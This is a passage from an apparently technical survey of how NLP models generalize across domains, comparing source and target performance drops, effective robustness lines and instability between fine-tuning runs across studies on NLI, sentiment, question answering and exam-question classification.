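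Gupta and colleagues consider 14 splits with an out-of-domain test set solved, because in each of them at least one model scored above 90% in-domain and lost no more than 3 points out of domain. In most of these splits, a small model met both criteria. They found that models trained on MNLI generalize well to its mismatched half and to SNLI, but not to DNLI, a set of inference pairs built from dialogue. GLUE-X includes the mismatched half and SNLI but leaves out DNLI.

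Sentiment classification and NLI have the least room for improvement on ordinary out-of-domain tests. Almost all the splits for paraphrase identification and for checking claims against evidence remained difficult. In reading comprehension, no model scored above 90 F1 while keeping its out-of-domain score close to its in-domain one. That result depends on the test sets the 177 papers used. These include NewsQA and Natural Questions, which differ from SQuAD in how people wrote the questions as well as in the text. On the *New York Times* questions of Miller and colleagues, which follow SQuAD's own procedure, BERT Large's F1 fell from 92.7 to 90.6, which would have met both criteria.

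The audit also has a selection effect, but in the opposite direction from BOSS's. A split counts as solved if any one of 19 models passes, so a developer who trains a single model on the same data may still see a larger drop. The 90% threshold also excludes tasks with labels so noisy that even a perfectly robust model would score below it.

The audit also reports the best score of any fine-tuned model on each challenge set, counting only models with at least 85% in-domain accuracy. On ANLI, the best scores were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% for the three rounds. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, had scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1% in 2019, so later and larger models had improved by 18 to 28 points without training on ANLI. Their ANLI scores were still 26 to 43 points below their in-domain accuracy.

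On HANS the best scores were 98.9% for the lexical overlap part, 71.2% for the constituent part and 70.3% for the subsequence part. The audit's table also gives 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which can't be right, because the three parts are equal in size and no model can have averaged more than 80.1%. According to the audit's text, none reached 85%. The swaps of subject and object that BERT always got wrong belong to the lexical overlap part, which the best model has now almost solved. Shortcuts about phrases and clauses still mislead models.

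Sentiment classifiers, by contrast, did well on their challenge sets. The best model scored 94.5% on IMDb reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, about 2 points below its in-domain accuracy. Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers state which kind of shift a test represents, since failure on a challenge set is weak evidence of how a model will perform on a different genre.

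They also found failures that neither kind of test reveals. They ran the models on CheckList, a set of simple tests of single abilities, such as handling negation or recognizing that two questions with different word order mean the same thing. Every model that they had trained to spot duplicate questions was more than 89% accurate on the standard test. On the 53 CheckList tests, overall accuracy was as low as 51%, and each model exceeded 95% on fewer than half of them. Larger models did better, but the gains levelled off as size increased.

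When a program generates hard items, some may end up with the wrong label, a risk that ANLI's checkers guarded against. Gupta and colleagues ran five programs that edit a text until a model changes its answer, then asked GPT-4 whether the original label was still correct. For three of the programs, GPT-4 judged that the label was no longer correct for about 40% of the edited MNLI pairs, so the model may have been right to change its answer on those pairs. This figure is rough because GPT-4 was wrong on an estimated 10 to 20% of the items.

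Training data may matter as much as model size. Gupta and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on WANLI. It scored 78.3% in-domain, lower than models trained on MNLI usually score, but it did not lose accuracy on any part of HANS or on edited versions of SNLI where other models do.

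## Experiments that train and test on every pair of domains

Measuring a target drop requires a model trained on the new domain, but test sets built from scratch usually have no matching training data. Calderon and colleagues therefore assembled a benchmark in which every domain has both training and test data. They trained a model on each domain and tested it on all the others.

### The design of the grid

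One task in a study by Calderon and colleagues has six domains: five Amazon product types and airline reviews. Testing every pair takes six training runs and produces a grid of 36 scores. Six are in-domain, and the other 30 each measure a shift in one direction, so books to appliances and appliances to books have separate scores. The study covered 21 models and more than 14,000 shifts in all. The researchers fine-tuned some models and prompted others with a few solved examples, whose domain counted as the source.

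The benchmark has seven tasks. Four are sentiment analysis, aspect-based sentiment analysis, NLI and extractive question answering. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the model must find each thing a review comments on and the attitude towards it. For example, from "great screen, but the battery dies by noon" it should return a positive judgement of the screen and a negative one of the battery. In the other three tasks, the model writes a summary, a title or a question about a passage.

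### The target drop and the source drop

SS and ST are again the scores of a source-trained model on the source and on the target. Let TT be the score of a model trained and tested on the target. Then

source drop = SS − ST,

target drop = TT − ST.

Subtracting the second line from the first removes ST, so

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT).

The term in brackets is the difference between the two in-domain scores. If it is positive, the target is harder than the source even for a model trained on it. (One appendix of the paper prints this relation with a sign reversed; the version above follows directly from the definitions.)

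Calderon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that scores 90 on its source domain and 75 on each of two new domains, a source drop of 15 in both cases. A model trained on the first new domain would score 80 there, so the target drop is 5, and the other 10 points of the source drop reflect a harder domain. A model trained on the second would score only 70 there, so the target drop is −5. The source-trained model does better, and a developer would gain nothing by paying for labels in that domain.

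Each of the two drops can be positive or not, which gives four kinds of shift. The first two rows of the table below are the paper's example, and the last two use invented scores.

| SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | The model loses points, and local training data would recover some of them |
| 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | The new domain is harder, and the model handles it as well as a local one |
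| 90 | 91 | 96 | −1 | 5 | The new domain is easier, which hides a real loss |
| 90 | 92 | 91 | −2 | −1 | There is no loss by either measure |

The third row is the easiest case to overlook, because a researcher who knows only the source drop would conclude that the model transfers perfectly.

In a complete grid, the average source drop equals the average target drop. For any one shift, the two drops differ by SS − TT. With n domains, each in-domain score is added n − 1 times across the grid, when its domain is the source, and subtracted n − 1 times, when its domain is the target, so the differences sum to zero. Hard domains therefore can't inflate the average over a full grid, whichever drop the researcher uses. The choice matters for individual shifts, for the worst shift in a grid, and for any benchmark where the shifts run in only one direction.

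### What fine-tuned models lost

In extractive question answering, the fine-tuned models scored 82.0 in-domain and 81.7 across domains. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, they scored 73.3 in-domain and 49.4 across domains, a loss of about a third.

The question-answering domains are topics within SQuAD, so moving from history to technology changes the subject but keeps Wikipedia's style, the same pool of question writers and the same habits in marking answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about question answering in general. When Miller and colleagues also changed the source of the text, models lost 14 points on Reddit. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the domains within a task are often similar, which probably makes the benchmark's shifts milder overall than many that developers meet.

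An average drop near zero can also hide large drops in single shifts. If history questions were 10 points harder than technology questions for every model, the source drop would be 10 from technology to history and −10 from history to technology, and the average would be zero. Both target drops would correctly be zero, since neither model would gain from training on the target domain.

Aspect-based sentiment analysis depends much more on the product than ordinary sentiment analysis does. A model trained on restaurant reviews learns to pick out words such as "waiter" and "pasta", but in laptop reviews it has to pick out words such as "keyboard" and "hinge". Ordinary sentiment analysis transfers more easily because a review has many words of praise or complaint that mean the same everywhere. The model can miss some of them and still choose the right label, whereas each word it misses in the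 aspect task is an error.

### GPT-4 with four examples

Calderon and colleagues also compared the best fine-tuned model for each task with large models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, that received four solved examples in the prompt. The comparison used three domains and 600 test items per task. At an accuracy near 80%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

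Fine-tuned models did better in-domain. In aspect-based sentiment, the best of them scored 74.4, against 51.0 for prompting with four examples. A prompted model can still score higher across domains if the fine-tuned model's drop exceeds its own by more than this gap. The gap here is 23.4 points, and the average fine-tuned model lost 23.9 points across domains on the full benchmark. These figures come from different sets of models and domains, but they suggest that a change of domain can erase nearly all of the fine-tuned models' advantage. In question answering, fine-tuned models lost only 0.3 points across domains, so a prompted model would have to be about as good as them in-domain to score higher across domains.

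Calderon and colleagues write in their abstract that prompted models "often surpass" fine-tuned ones across domains, but in their table GPT models do so in three of the seven tasks. "Often" is generous, and a developer who read only the abstract might expect prompting to win by default. The paper also understates the prompted models' performance when it says that fine-tuned models beat every prompted model outside the GPT family. The table shows exceptions across domains in sentiment and aspect-based sentiment.

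These models are from 2023, and the in-domain gap between prompted and fine-tuned models in aspect-based sentiment analysis has since narrowed. The gap was still there when *LLaMA-Based Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Šmíd, Přibáň and Král, 2025) tested openly available models on eight English datasets. A fine-tuned Orca 2 did best on all four versions of the task, while every model struggled when it had no examples or only a few. *Prompting Is All You Need* (Hellwig, Donhauser and colleagues, 2026) had a model answer the same prompt several times with the parts of the answer in different orders, and restricted its output to valid answers. With a few examples, this method matched or beat fine-tuned models across five datasets. If prompted models no longer start 23 points behind, they should also win more often across domains, although neither paper measured that.

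Calderon and colleagues didn't control for whether models had seen the labelled data in pretraining either. Their texts come from public sources such as Amazon and Wikipedia, and a model that had seen the labelled data for every domain would show almost no drop in performance between domains, even if it weren't robust.

### Why hard test sets exaggerate the problem

The identity explains why studies that rely on challenge sets report such large losses. Researchers choose these targets for their difficulty, so SS − TT is usually positive and adds to the source drop. The differences cancel in a full grid, where the hard domains are also sources, but challenge sets are used only as targets. BOSS, which selected test sets partly for their difficulty, also uses them only as targets. Calderon and colleagues conclude that moving to a harder domain can often account for a large source drop.

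Some challenge sets are easy for a model trained on them, and on these the source drop can understate the failure to transfer. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, pretrained BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 22.0 points lower on HANS than on MNLI. Models trained on HANS itself quickly reached 100%, so the target drop is 37.5 points. By this measure, the MNLI model's failure on HANS is almost entirely a failure to transfer.

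ANLI is probably different, because its items are likely to stay hard even after a model trains on them, so the target drop should be smaller than the source drop. Therefore, only some challenge sets exaggerate the problem, and researchers have to train on data of the same kind to find out which.

The target drop also has weaknesses. TT depends on how much labelled data the target domain has, so the comparison is fair only if the domains have similar amounts, as they did in the sentiment and NLI parts of this benchmark. Differences in labelling, such as the varying use of "neutral", count as a loss of performance too, even if the imported model interpreted every text correctly.

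### A complete grid for exam questions

*Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (Faraji, Molavi and colleagues, 2026) publishes a small grid in full, so both drops can be calculated for every shift. The paper classifies exam questions by Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks what a question requires of a student, from remembering a fact to creating something new. The five datasets contain 4,179 questions. Teachers and researchers wrote four of the datasets, and Scaria and colleagues generated the fifth with a language model.

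Faraji and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 80% of one dataset, measured its in-domain score on the remaining 20%, and then tested it on the other four datasets. The table gives their F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100, with in-domain scores in bold. Each dataset is named after its first author, with its size in brackets. The bottom row gives scores for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, prompted with an instruction and no examples.

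| Trained on | Yahya | Sangodiah | Mohammed | Gani | Scaria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahya (600) | **84** | 58 | 69 | 61 | 68 |
| Sangodiah (415) | 47 | **80** | 48 | 76 | 53 |
| Mohammed (126) | 46 | 37 | **76** | 31 | 36 |
| Gani (1,200) | 56 | 68 | 59 | **91** | 52 |
| Scaria (1,838) | 55 | 53 | 58 | 60 | **84** |
| GPT-5, no examples | 75 | 71 | 76 | 75 | 75 |

BERT's average score is 83 in-domain and 55 across datasets, a loss of 28 points. The average loss is always the same for both drops in a full grid.

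The two measures rank individual shifts differently. BERT lost only 4 points from Sangodiah to Gani but 23 from Gani to Sangodiah. Faraji and colleagues suggest that transfer works better from Sangodiah because its questions already cover the variety in Gani's. The target drops don't support this. On Gani, the model trained on Sangodiah scores 15 points below the one trained on Gani, which scores 91. In the other direction, the gap is 12 points. Most of the apparent asymmetry arises because BERT scores higher when trained and tested on Gani than when trained and tested on Sangodiah. An older classifier without pretraining, a support vector machine that gives extra weight to verbs, gained 2 points from Sangodiah to Gani, although training on Gani would have given it another 12.

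The worst shift by either measure is from Mohammed to Gani, where BERT has a source drop of 45 points and a target drop of 60. BERT trained on about 100 questions from Mohammed, so the loss reflects a shortage of data as well as an unfamiliar domain. The in-domain score on Mohammed is also unreliable because it comes from about 25 questions.

Pretraining raised the scores on this task but did not reduce the drop across datasets. BERT was more accurate than the support vector machine both in-domain (83 against 76) and across datasets (55 against 51), and it scored higher on 15 of the 20 shifts. Its average loss was slightly larger, at 28 points against 25, but most of that difference came from the shifts that start from the small Mohammed dataset. Without them, the losses are 26 and 25.

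GPT-5 without examples scored between 71 and 76 on every dataset and beat the fine-tuned BERT on 19 of the 20 shifts, so it looks like the better choice for a teacher with no labelled questions. It scored between 76 and 84 with selected examples and lists of typical verbs in the prompt, but Faraji and colleagues took those from the dataset they were testing on. That makes the test in-domain by Calderon and colleagues' definition, so the experiment can't show how well GPT-5 does with examples from a different dataset. On Mohammed, GPT-5 scored 81 and BERT 76, probably because BERT had so little training data, although Faraji and colleagues write that the prompted models didn't surpass the fine-tuned ones within a dataset.

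Teachers label such questions differently, and Faraji and colleagues stress that the same question can belong to different levels in different courses. A question that asks for a proof tests memory rather than reasoning if the lecturer went through the proof in class. Some of the 28 points must therefore come from differences in labeling.

### How well measured distance predicts the loss

Calderon and colleagues tested whether drops grow with the divergence between domains, as the theoretical bound suggests. In their grids, measured divergence predicted the drops only weakly.

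The formulas show several reasons why a distance between domains can fail to predict the drop. The divergence in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is the same in both directions, so it would predict the same loss from Sangodiah to Gani as from Gani to Sangodiah, where BERT's source drops were 4 and 23, respectively. Any such measure also ignores the labels, so it cannot detect a change in labelling rules or in the difficulty of the domain, both of which directly affect the source drop. The target drop removes the effect of difficulty and should be easier to predict, but it still includes the effect of the labels. When all the domains of a task are similar, the drops are small and mostly noise, so there is little for a distance to predict.

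Models also differ in how much a given shift affects them. Naver Labs Europe's *Reducing risks and advancing the decision-making process for Natural language Processing Models* describes experiments in which shifts of the same measured size affected different models differently, so a given divergence doesn't correspond to a fixed drop in performance. The lab therefore calibrates each model separately. The developer collects a few labelled test sets from various domains, measures the model's drop and the divergence on each, and fits a straight line through the points. The line then predicts the drop on a new domain from its unlabelled text. This requires some annotation, but none in the new domain. The method works only as well as the test sets represent the domains where the model will be used, and a new domain with unusual labelling rules would still lie far from the line.

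### Other grids

Later studies with similar designs have mostly looked at other tasks, and their results vary with the direction of the shift. The clearest case is *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025), which covers identifying how two names in a text are related, for example that a person was born in a city. Scores almost always fell when the dataset changed. A LLaMA model fine-tuned on the dataset TACRED-RE and tested on another, NYT, scored about 30 points higher than the zero-shot model and about 20 higher than the model with TACRED-RE examples in its prompt. In the opposite direction, every method that used NYT data scored lower on TACRED-RE than the zero-shot model, and prompting with NYT examples lowered the score least. Testing only one direction would have led to a wrong conclusion about which method is more robust.

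Fine-tuned models can also beat stronger prompted ones on a new dataset. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), which studies NLI pairs whose hypothesis is implied rather than stated, trained a model on three datasets and tested it on the fourth. With NormBank held out, the model was more accurate on it than GPT-4 or Claude-3, even though their prompts included examples from all four datasets. The four datasets are parts of one corpus, so the fine-tuned model may have learned labelling conventions that carried over to NormBank.

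By contrast, few-shot prompting generalized better in *Reasoning over Object Descriptions Improves Coreference Resolution in Task-Based Dialogue Systems* (2026). The task was to identify which item a shopper means in a conversation about fashion or furniture. Classifiers trained on one of these domains scored about 71 in fashion and 79 in furniture when tested on the same domain, and much lower when tested on the other. All the models did better on furniture because there were fewer objects to choose from. This difference in difficulty distorts the source drop, making it look smaller than it is from fashion to furniture and larger in the reverse direction.

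The choice of source can greatly affect how well prompted models perform. *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering* (2025) reports results for a grid of seven sources and five targets, with 500 test questions per target. On one target, randomly chosen examples from a set of easy science questions gave a score of 85.4, and examples from MNLI gave 70.2. Both sources were different datasets from the target, so out-of-domain prompting scores on that target vary by at least 15 points.

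Some of these grids instead compare each score with the same model's score without any source data. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) does this for prompts on reasoning tasks, with the zero-shot score as the baseline. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) does it for opinion surveys, where the aim is to make a model's answers follow the same distribution as people's. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the questions about one topic, such as COVID or the environment, and tested it on the others. Fine-tuning brought the model's answers closer to people's in all but one of the pairs.

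This baseline shows whether fine-tuning on data from another domain is better than no fine-tuning, which the two drops don't measure. Such fine-tuning can make a model worse. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025), a Llama model with 3 billion weights labelled 63.6% of Flipkart reviews correctly before fine-tuning and 46.1% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. This case is extreme because mathematics is a different task as well as a different domain, but the NYT results in relation extraction show the same kind of harm within a single task.

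Unequal amounts of data made the exam-question grid hard to interpret, and they are a problem for most grids built from existing datasets. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) applies the design to hate speech in 14 languages, fine-tuning a separate LLaMA-3-8B model on each language and testing it on all of them. To control for size, the researchers also trained a single model on 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless texts from every language. Training each single-domain model on the same number of examples would make drops in performance on target domains comparable across a whole grid.

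## Patterns across hundreds of models and within training runs

A grid needs a training run for every domain, which limits how many models researchers can compare. They can instead use a single source domain, test hundreds of models on it and on other datasets, and measure how out-of-domain scores rise with in-domain scores.

### The line and the height above it

Each model is one point on a scatter plot, with its in-domain score on the horizontal axis and its out-of-domain score on the vertical axis. A model on the diagonal scores the same in both domains. For many pairs of datasets, the points lie close to a single line below the diagonal.

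Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, after testing 204 image classifiers. They compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% out of domain with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher out of domain but loses 14 points instead of 5. Neither the out-of-domain score nor the drop shows how much a model at 90% normally loses. They therefore fit a line relating out-of-domain to in-domain accuracy across ordinary models, and measure how far above it a given model lies.

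Researchers usually rescale both axes before fitting the line, because a point means more near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. The logit of a score x, written as a fraction, is

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The first step raises the logit by 0.70 and the second by 0.04. With SS and ST again standing for a model's scores on the source and target, the line predicts

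β(SS) = expit(w × logit(SS) + b),

where expit turns a logit back into a score, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the line. Then

effective robustness = ST − β(SS).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line has w = 1 and b = −1.10. A model that scores 90% in-domain has a logit of 2.20. Subtracting 1.10 leaves 1.10, the logit of 75%, so the line predicts a score of 75% out of domain. The same steps give 50% for a model that scores 75% in-domain. The table applies this line to four invented models.

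| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Source drop | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 75 | 15 | 75 | 0 |
| B | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 75 | 62 | 13 | 50 | 12 |
| D | 90 | 72 | 18 | 75 | −3 |

B has a much larger source drop than A, but both lie on the line, so B is a weaker model, though no less robust than its in-domain score predicts. C has the highest effective robustness, but A and D score higher out of domain, so a developer would do better with either of them. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in a model's out-of-domain score when a given method is applied to it. On a test built from video frames, image models trained to resist deliberate tampering with images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for one standard network that training lowered accuracy on the shifted test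 by an average of 8.5 points.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. On most of their shifts, a linear fit to in-domain accuracy explained over 95% of the variation in rescaled out-of-domain accuracy. Training longer or on more images moved a model along the line. The theoretical bounds do not imply such a regular pattern.

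A single line does not fit the models in every case. In classifying tissue samples for breast cancer, models that were 95% accurate on their training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new hospital. On wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models without pretraining. So whether pretraining gives effective robustness depends on the shift, even within image classification.

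### Over 350 question-answering models

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, did the same for extractive question answering. They tested over 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion weights. The source was SQuAD, and the targets were 15 other datasets, including the four re-collected SQuAD sets and most of the MRQA collection. The vertical axis of their main plot is a model's average F1 on the 15 targets.

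Most of the models were fine-tuned on SQuAD in the standard way, which adds a new layer that marks the start and end of the answer and then updates all the weights. These models fell on one line regardless of architecture, with BERT-style, T5-style and GPT-style models equally robust for a given SQuAD score. The line was well below the diagonal, and the best models on SQuAD lost the most out of domain.

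Methods meant to improve robustness did not move models off the line relating in-domain to out-of-domain performance. Awadalla and colleagues tried FreeLB, which had the best average in BOSS, and RXF, a related method that also adds noise during training. Neither gave a noticeable gain, nor did adapters or LoRA, which freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones. The adapter and LoRA results don't rule out that fine-tuning harms a model by overwriting good pretrained features, as in Kumar and colleagues' theorem, because the added weights still change the model's representations.

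The exceptions were zero-shot models and in-context models, which had one or four SQuAD examples in the prompt. Both kinds lay well above the line. The best in-context model had about the same average out-of-domain score as the best fine-tuned model, although its SQuAD score was more than 10 points lower.

Effective robustness can overstate how well in-context models do. Two models with the same out-of-domain score are equally useful on new text, and the in-context model counts as more robust only because it is worse on SQuAD. Part of that deficit may come from not knowing how long a span the annotators mark. But Awadalla and colleagues cut test passages to 200 tokens for in-context models, which may have removed the answer from some longer passages and lowered the models' scores.

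A third group also lay above the line. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned some models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. Models that learned to write out the answer as text, using their existing output layer, were more robust than those given a new layer to mark the answer, which stayed close to the line for full fine-tuning. So using few examples was not enough by itself to give effective robustness, and the form of fine-tuning also mattered.

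Among the GPT models in this third group, increasing the number of examples from 16 to 1,024 raised the SQuAD score and lowered effective robustness. Awadalla and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning specializes a model to its source dataset. This comparison is more informative than the one between in-context and fine-tuned models because it compares each model with itself. The in-context models differ from most of the fine-tuned ones in size, architecture and pretraining text, as well as in how they learned the task.

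Some of the 15 targets departed from the average. On the new Wikipedia questions, all models were close to the diagonal. On SearchQA, which consists of quiz questions, the only zero-shot and in-context models with an advantage were two of the larger ones, GPT-J and OPT-175B. That fits the suspicion that the prompted models' large lead on SearchQA in BOSS came from answers they had already learned in pretraining. On DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved slowly until they reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD and quickly after that. This resembles the bent line, one of the three shapes that Yuan and colleagues found.

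All of these findings are based on one source dataset. Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned each model only once, though six runs of RoBERTa Large with different data orders and starting weights had nearly the same average effective robustness.

### Learning from fewer examples

If fine-tuning on more examples lowers robustness, a more sample-efficient model, meaning one that needs fewer labelled examples to reach a given in-domain score, might be more robust. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* The argument is that a model can learn a spurious cue only from examples that contain it. In SNLI, for instance, the word "cat" is associated with the contradiction label, and a model can't learn that association if none of its training examples contain the word.

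Testing the idea requires models with equal in-domain scores, which are hard to produce on demand. Liu and colleagues instead trained each model on random subsets of different sizes and joined the results into a curve of out-of-domain score against in-domain score. They could then compare two curves at the same in-domain score.

They changed one thing at a time, comparing five sizes of BERT and then versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. They also compared standard fine-tuning with prompt-based fine-tuning, in which the model fills in a missing word in a written question about the text. Larger models and more pretraining text improved sample efficiency, but prompt-based fine-tuning did so only when training data were scarce. The table shows the effect of each change on average robustness.

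| Change | Sentiment | NLI | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Higher | About the same | About the same |
| More pretraining text | Higher | Higher | About the same |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | Higher with few examples | Higher with few examples | Not tested |

Sample efficiency is therefore a poor predictor of robustness. In question answering, neither a larger model nor more pretraining text affected robustness at a given in-domain score. The gain from prompt-based fine-tuning disappeared after about 130 training examples for sentiment and 1,000 for NLI, so it helps only developers with very little labelled data.

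Average effects also did not reliably hold for single pairs of datasets. More pretraining text helped in the move from SQuAD to questions on biomedical abstracts, although it did not help question answering on average. Prompt-based fine-tuning did not improve robustness in the move from MNLI to SNLI. When BERT moved from SST to IMDb, larger versions were less robust than smaller ones because they did better on SST but no better on IMDb. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the greater length of IMDb reviews, because a larger model is no better at handling texts longer than those it trained on. In the 2020 comparison, BERT Large also lost slightly more than BERT Base on that shift.

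In this study, zero-shot prompting scored on or below the curve for prompt-based fine-tuning, even with OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which is far larger than BERT. This doesn't directly contradict Awadalla and colleagues, who studied a different task and compared zero-shot models with standard fine-tuning, which adds a new answer layer and is an easier baseline to beat.

Awadalla and colleagues found no strong relation between model size and effective robustness for BERT and GPT-2 in question answering, and Liu and colleagues found none in question answering or NLI. In sentiment analysis, larger models were more robust on average. Larger models still tend to score higher on new domains in all three tasks, because they score higher in-domain and out-of-domain scores tend to rise with in-domain scores. The studies cover models that are small by current standards. Even the largest RoBERTa in the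 pretraining comparison was trained on only a billion tokens, about a third as many as the original BERT.

### Differences between runs of one model

Plots with one point per model hide how much a single model varies between fine-tuning runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports the results of fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but their accuracy on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. On a scatter plot these copies would form a nearly vertical strip, so no line could predict their HANS accuracy from their in-domain accuracy.

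Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured accuracy on 15 NLI test sets at many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and calculated the correlations between test sets. The correlation was above 0.95 among MNLI's two halves and SNLI, but much lower between these standard sets and challenge sets. On a challenge set about numbers, accuracy could differ dramatically between neighbouring checkpoints. Choosing the checkpoint with the best MNLI score is therefore a reasonable way to find a model that does well on SNLI, but for some challenge sets it is close to choosing at random.

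Zhou and colleagues traced the instability to how people build these test sets. If a model's answers to 1,000 questions were independent coin flips, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. But the 1,000 pairs from one HANS template are near-copies, so the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Its accuracy on that template can jump from 0% to 100% after a small change in its weights. A challenge set with thousands of items may therefore contain only a few dozen independent tests.

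Some of the differences between runs are systematic. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) sorts fine-tuned NLI models into groups by the geometry of their weights. Two models are in the same group, or basin, if moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other does not raise the error much along the way. The groups relied on different shortcuts, one on word overlap and another on sentence structure. Some runs became trapped in a basin, and more training moved them further from the others. These results link a model's behaviour on a challenge set to the geometry of its weights, which brings the explanation closer to a mechanism.

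### Whether one good result predicts another

Most papers on generalization report one out-of-domain test set per task, which is informative only if a model that does well on one set also does well on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this for NLI in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. Scores on two test sets tend to rise together as a model gets better at the task, which would make a plain correlation misleading, so they first removed the effect of the in-domain score.

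They fine-tuned a model and, at each checkpoint t, recorded its in-domain score and its score on every out-of-domain set d. For each set they fitted a curve f that predicts the out-of-domain score from the in-domain one. The residual is the part that the curve misses:

e(t, d) = score on d at t − f(in-domain score at t).

The partial correlation between two test sets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals across checkpoints. Each residual is a kind of effective robustness, measured relative to other checkpoints of the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checkpoint scores 85% in-domain, for which the curves predict 60% on HANS and 55% on ANLI. If it actually scores 65% and 51%, its residuals are +5 and −4 points. If the residuals usually have opposite signs like this, the partial correlation is negative, and a checkpoint that looks robust on HANS will tend to look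 fragile on ANLI.

Boglioni and colleagues used Meta's OPT models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models, with up to 32 billion weights. They trained the models on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other datasets. They removed the neutral class from all the datasets so that differences in how annotators use it could not affect the results. This leaves two classes, so chance accuracy is 50%. The table gives average accuracy over three runs for the largest model in each family, after training on 128 SNLI examples.

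| Test set | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science exams) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE (general entailment) | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI (pronouns) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT-30B and OLMo2 have similar in-domain scores and similar scores on MNLI and RTE, but OPT leads by 16 points on science questions, and OLMo2 leads by 20 or more on pronouns and scrambled paraphrases. OPT-30B scores 86.0% on MNLI and is at chance on PAWS, so a researcher who reported only one of these results would reach the opposite conclusion about how well the model generalizes from one who reported only the other.

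The partial correlations had no consistent pattern either. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not grow stronger with model size, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI barely changed their average strength. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that agreement between two test sets is not a fixed property of the pair, and they recommend that researchers test on several sets.

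The scores support that recommendation more firmly than the correlations do. OPT-30B is within about 3 points of chance on ANLI, WNLI and PAWS. When a model is guessing, its residuals are mostly noise, and correlations between them can easily have either sign. OLMo2-32B provides stronger evidence because it is clearly above chance on all seven out-of-domain sets. Its scores were also steadier during training, while OPT's rose and fell unpredictably. All the training sets were tiny, and the results might be more regular with thousands of examples.

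### What a correlation says about causes

A tight line between in-domain and out-of-domain scores across hundreds of models suggests that improving the first will improve the second, but a third factor, such as better pretraining, could raise both. Experiments that change one thing about one model are better evidence. The 2021 image study by Miller and colleagues varied training-set size and training time in this way, and both scores rose along the line. So in-domain improvement probably carries over for ordinary changes of data source, but the NLI results above show that this can't be assumed for challenge sets.

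The line relating in-domain to out-of-domain performance can slope downwards. If a cue predicts one label in the source domain and the opposite label in the target, models that rely on it more will do better in the source domain and worse in the target. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) presents such cases and criticizes the common practice of choosing models by in-domain score. When the two scores conflict, this practice selects the wrong model for the target domain.

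Noise in the training labels can also reverse the slope. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes an experiment on images of digits whose colour matched the label less often in the test data than in training. Models with higher in-domain accuracy did better on the test data when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were. The slope also reversed on satellite photographs with noisy labels, but it stayed positive if training stopped before the model had memorized the errors.

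Even when models with higher in-domain accuracy do better on an out-of-domain test set overall, they may do worse on part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* introduces a method that searches a test set for groups of examples where this happens. On widely used benchmarks, some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Any such search will find some groups, so their size matters more than their existence. Average accuracy would mislead a developer whose users mostly write the kind of text in such a group.

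### An in-domain axis for models trained on everything

The horizontal axis is harder to interpret for a zero-shot model than for a model that learned the task from SQuAD, because a zero-shot model has no source domain. For the zero-shot model, SQuAD is one of sixteen tests, and the researcher chose to put it on the horizontal axis.

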